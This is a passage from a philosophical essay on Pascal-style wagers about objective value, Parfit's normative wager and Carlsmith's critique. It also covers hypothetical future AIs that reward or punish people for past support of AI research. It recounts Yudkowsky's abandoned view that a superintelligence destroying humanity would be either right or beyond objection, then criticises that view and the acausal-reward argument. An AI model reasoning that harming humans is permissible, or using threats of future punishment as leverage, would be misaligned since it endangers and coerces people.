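Funding the research is worth 1.2 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.7, which is better than keeping the money but worse than treating patients, which is worth 3. The last column has no effect on this ranking, so the foundation can't use the wager to avoid comparing the other three columns. Research would rank first if its findings improved later medical help enough to raise the value of research in the first column above about 8.3. That may be true of some research, but the foundation would need evidence for it.

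As with inquiry about religion, the result depends on which options are compared. Most values favour finding out something about value over never thinking about it, but far fewer favour finding out as much as possible. A person who cares about her neighbours may already know enough to help them, just as Sharadin's buyer with one dollar already has enough for a stick of gum. Hasan points out that Rishi's conclusion could make ordinary kindness a moral loss, because the resources could have gone into acquiring knowledge.

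Hasan suggests shortening the list by discarding any system that contradicts itself, since an objective morality would have to be consistent. He compares two endless roads, one with nothing but sand and one with a single bottle of Gatorade somewhere along it. The bottle is hard to find, but only a traveller on the second road has any chance of finding it. This filter is sensible but weak, because a consistent morality could either require the search or forbid it.

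Avoiding extinction is a stronger candidate for a common act than acquiring knowledge. As Hasan points out, nobody can learn anything if everyone is dead, and most moral views give other reasons to keep people alive.

### Kahane, Parfit and the contrary value

In *If Nothing Matters*, the philosopher Guy Kahane starts from much the same thought as the search argument but gives nearly opposite advice. He defines nihilism as the view that nothing has final value and there are no reasons to want, do or feel anything. He thinks people who came to believe it would gradually stop caring about most things. That wouldn't matter if nihilism is true, but if it is false, they would have stopped caring about things that do matter, which would be a great loss. He concludes that people have practical reasons not to believe in nihilism and not to try to find out whether it is true.

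The search argument leaves out the risk of wrongly concluding that nothing matters. Suppose something does matter, and a searcher has a 60% chance of discovering what it is, a 10% chance of concluding that nothing does, and a 30% chance of learning nothing. The search is then harmful on average if the false conclusion is more than six times as bad as the discovery is good.

Whether it would be that bad depends on psychology. Beardsley (2022), in *Can Pascal's Wager Save Morality from Ockham's Razor?*, doubts that people would stop caring about justice or suffering just because they no longer thought these things mattered independently of anyone's attitudes. The blogger asunyan, in *Wagers*, puts the probability of some effect on behaviour at perhaps 70%. Even a small effect could add up across many people, but it would still fall far short of the general loss of concern that Kahane expects.

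Beardsley prefers an argument from the end of Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011). The argument concerns irreducibly normative truths, which are truths about what people ought to do or believe that nobody could restate as facts about desires, laws or customs.

| | Some such truths exist | None exist |
|---|---|---|
| Believe that they exist | Believe what one ought to | Neutral |
| Believe that they don't | Believe what one ought not to | Neutral |
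| Suspend judgement | Fail to believe what one ought to | Neutral |

If normative truths exist, Parfit says, one of them is that we ought to believe that they do. If none exist, there is nothing we ought to believe, so believing in them can't be a normative mistake. Believing in them superdominates the other options, in the sense Hájek used for Pascal's first argument. Beardsley adds the principle that people have at least some reason to do whatever superdominates. Having such a reason would itself be a normative truth, so Beardsley infers that at least one exists. A nihilist will reject the principle, since on her view nobody has a reason to do anything. Beardsley accepts that the argument is circular in a way, but says that the usual case against moral facts, which appeals to simplicity, is circular too.

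According to Beardsley, Parfit's wager also escapes the "other Gods" objection. The counterpart of a contrary god would be a normative truth that people ought not to believe in normative truths, and Beardsley thinks any such view would be utterly unmotivated. asunyan disagrees, arguing that people might sometimes be obliged not to believe what is true. Some utilitarians, for instance, have argued that people who always tried to maximise happiness would produce less of it. Similarly, if people ought to relieve suffering, and believing in moral truths made them cruel to anyone who disagreed, perhaps they ought not to believe in moral truths.

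This possibility belongs in the table. asunyan thinks it much less likely than Parfit's alternative, and so still favours belief, but this relies on a judgement about credences, which Parfit's argument was supposed to make unnecessary. asunyan later stopped believing in objective morality but still found Parfit's wager somewhat tenable. Even if the wager succeeds, it shows only that people should believe in some normative truth or other, so the foundation would still not know where to send its grant.

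### Concerns that remain if nothing matters objectively

In all these arguments, the case in which nothing matters counts as zero, or something like it. Dan Fabulich (1999), in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, objected that Yudkowsky had left out a third possibility, in which goals have value only to particular people. If that possibility is right, people still have real reasons for acting, and those reasons count in the calculation. Fabulich imagined an AI taking him apart for materials. The AI might value the result and he might not, and on this view neither would be mistaken. He would then be right to oppose building the AI.

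Yudkowsky used to answer fears that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity by arguing that either this would be the right thing to do, or nothing was right and the objection had no force. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he describes how he began to doubt this argument in 2000, when he realized that some people would prefer an AI not to kill them even if life were meaningless. At first he treated this as a minor flaw and considered what fallback goals an AI should have if it found no objective ones. Working on the details led him to abandon the argument.

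He also came to think that he had misunderstood utility by treating it as a substance that a meaningless world lacked. As Yudkowsky points out, the case would also drop out of the decision if every outcome were worth 100. It drops out only if the outcomes have equal value, which nihilism doesn't imply.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith develops this last point in an essay against what he calls the realist's wager. Some philosophers think it unlikely that there are moral facts over and above the natural world, but act as if there are, because they think almost nothing would matter otherwise. Carlsmith replies that if nihilism is true, there are no facts about what people should do, so they aren't required to be indifferent and are free to care about their families. Philosophers who make this wager confuse having no objective ranking of two options with having one that ranks them equally. Martin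 made a similar mistake when he treated ∞ − ∞ as zero.

Carlsmith illustrates what the wager would commit people to with an imaginary angel called Martha, who knows the truth about morality and offers a choice of two buttons. The red one saves one life if there are moral facts beyond the natural world, and does nothing otherwise. The blue one saves *N* lives if there are no such facts. Suppose a person gives 10% credence to these extra facts, 1% to things mattering in a purely natural world, and 89% to nihilism. If she counts only lives that matter objectively or in some other normative sense, red saves 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 of a life on average and blue saves 0.01 × *N*. So if *N* is 9, she should press red, choosing a 10% chance of saving one person over a 90% chance of saving nine.

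Most people would surely press the blue button. Perhaps they are less confident of nihilism than they say, or perhaps they would care about those nine people even if nihilism were true. Carlsmith suspects these two explanations are more similar than they seem. Either way, the last column of the table shouldn't contain only zeros.

The conclusion can reverse if the project's value is not zero when there is no objective value. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.1 that objective value exists, and a risky project to discover it would be worth 100 if it does. If it doesn't, the project would still harm people in ways she cares about, and she counts that harm as −20. Ignoring the harm, the project's expected value is 0.1 × 100 = 10. Including it, the expected value is 10 − 0.9 × 20 = −8.

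A supporter of the project could say that objective value matters ten times as much as anything people merely care about. The first term then becomes 100, and the project looks worthwhile again. Carlsmith has some sympathy for such adjustments but notes that they are hard to limit. God's commands might carry more weight than impersonal moral facts, and someone could always invent a being whose commands carried more still. The same problem arose when a critic used surreal numbers to give Apollo an infinitely better heaven.

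Hasan's argument for acting as if we have free will is safer, because if we don't have it, there is no choice for us to get wrong. By contrast, a person who thinks nothing matters objectively still has choices and can still regret them.

A fairly modest version of the search argument remains. Carlsmith thinks many views about morality make it reasonable to aim for "a wise and empowered future", in which people can understand these questions better, and to reduce suffering and help people flourish. asunyan also notes that mainstream moral systems mostly agree about simple cases, which makes them less like rival gods. Unlike Yudkowsky's original project, these aims make sense both to people who believe in objective value and to people who just want their children to be safe.

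### AIs that might reward or punish past conduct

Suppose a powerful future AI would reward people who had helped create it, or penalise people who hadn't. If the stakes were high enough, even a small chance of this might seem to give people a reason to help now. Some people reply, in a version of the many-gods objection, that a different AI might want the opposite, so trying to please one could displease another.

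The counterargument to this answer is based on instrumental convergence. An AI would have to exist before it could pursue any goal, so all of these AIs would benefit from earlier support for AI research. Supporting research would then resemble the single ticket valid in all three lotteries. Critics reply that nobody knows the full range of possible minds, and that some AI might penalise people for supporting AI research in general, or for failing to support that particular AI.

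This reply overstates our ignorance. Developers build AIs for a purpose, so future AIs won't be random selections from all possible minds. A randomly chosen mind would almost certainly be unable to do anything useful, whereas even an AI that ended up making nothing but paperclips would probably have started as a tool for making them. The likely AIs therefore come from a tiny part of the range of possible minds, though that part may still contain an enormous number of them. So a critic can't assume that AIs with opposite policies cancel out, just as a critic can't assume that God and a contrary god do.

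But the counter's more basic fault is that a benefit to the AI isn't a benefit to the person who supported it. She has a reason to act only if the AI would treat her differently because of what she did. Suppose she gives up 1 unit to support research, and an AI that responded to her support would either give her 100 units or take 100 away.

| | An AI rewards supporters | An AI penalises supporters | No AI does either |
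|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.997 |
| Support research | 99 | −101 | −1 |
| Don't support it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Supporting research is worth 0.198 − 0.101 − 0.997, or about −0.9, even though she thinks a reward is twice as likely as a penalty. The AIs in the last column may all have benefited from her support. To change the result, someone would have to show that these AIs would also reward her for it.

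Most future AIs probably wouldn't reward people for their past conduct. By the time an AI existed, it couldn't change what people had done earlier, and rewarding them would use resources it could spend on its own goals. An AI calculating pi would do better to spend those resources on keeping its computers running. It is also unlikely to have information about most people's past conduct, or any interest in it.

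Defenders might reply that an AI could gain from a policy of rewarding supporters if people predicted the policy and acted on it. Decision theorists call this acausal trade, in which two parties who can't communicate each act on their reasoning about what the other would do. But people today can't examine the reasoning of an AI that nobody has built. If they would behave the same way whatever its real policy was, the AI would gain nothing by keeping to a policy of rewarding them.

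Larger stakes would make small differences in credence matter again. With a reward or penalty of a million units, supporting research would be worth 999, but that result would depend entirely on the difference between 0.002 and 0.001, for which nobody has evidence. Believers can at least cite scriptures and witnesses for their claims about what God rewards. Hiller and Hasan's appeal to symmetry, which worked poorly against Christianity and Islam, is therefore much more convincing here. Few developers have any reason to build an AI that repays people for their past conduct, so their influence mostly adds probability to the last column.

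The claim that every AI would benefit is also doubtful. Research that helps one AI may help its rivals. An AI might owe its existence to earlier research and still prefer that people had supported less of it.

### Norms that many agents might share

Another approach is to look for norms that many powerful agents would accept if they reasoned about one another, rather than to try to please any particular AI. These agents include ones in distant civilisations that could never exchange messages. Supporters of this approach expect the norms to be fairly ordinary. One candidate is respect for boundaries, such as getting consent before entering someone's home, or not putting false beliefs into the mind of someone who trusts you. On a larger scale, a civilisation would ask before visiting another's planet.

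Respecting boundaries is a more promising common act than supporting AI research. Agents with very different goals have boundaries of some kind, and most would presumably want others to respect them. But an agent can want protection for itself without wanting to protect anyone else. An agent that was certain it had no equals would have little to gain from a shared rule. Uncertainty about whether something stronger exists would give it some reason for restraint, though there is no obvious reason for that uncertainty to fully offset its power.

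Even the supporters of this idea don't expect AIs to discover such norms and obey them automatically, so they don't offer it as a solution to making AI safe. People can also see why they should be honest and ask for consent without imagining distant civilisations. As with living well in the religious case, the agents' agreement adds a little to reasons that people already have. It also leaves the harder choices open, because people who all value consent can still disagree about whether anyone may build a superintelligence without asking everyone else.
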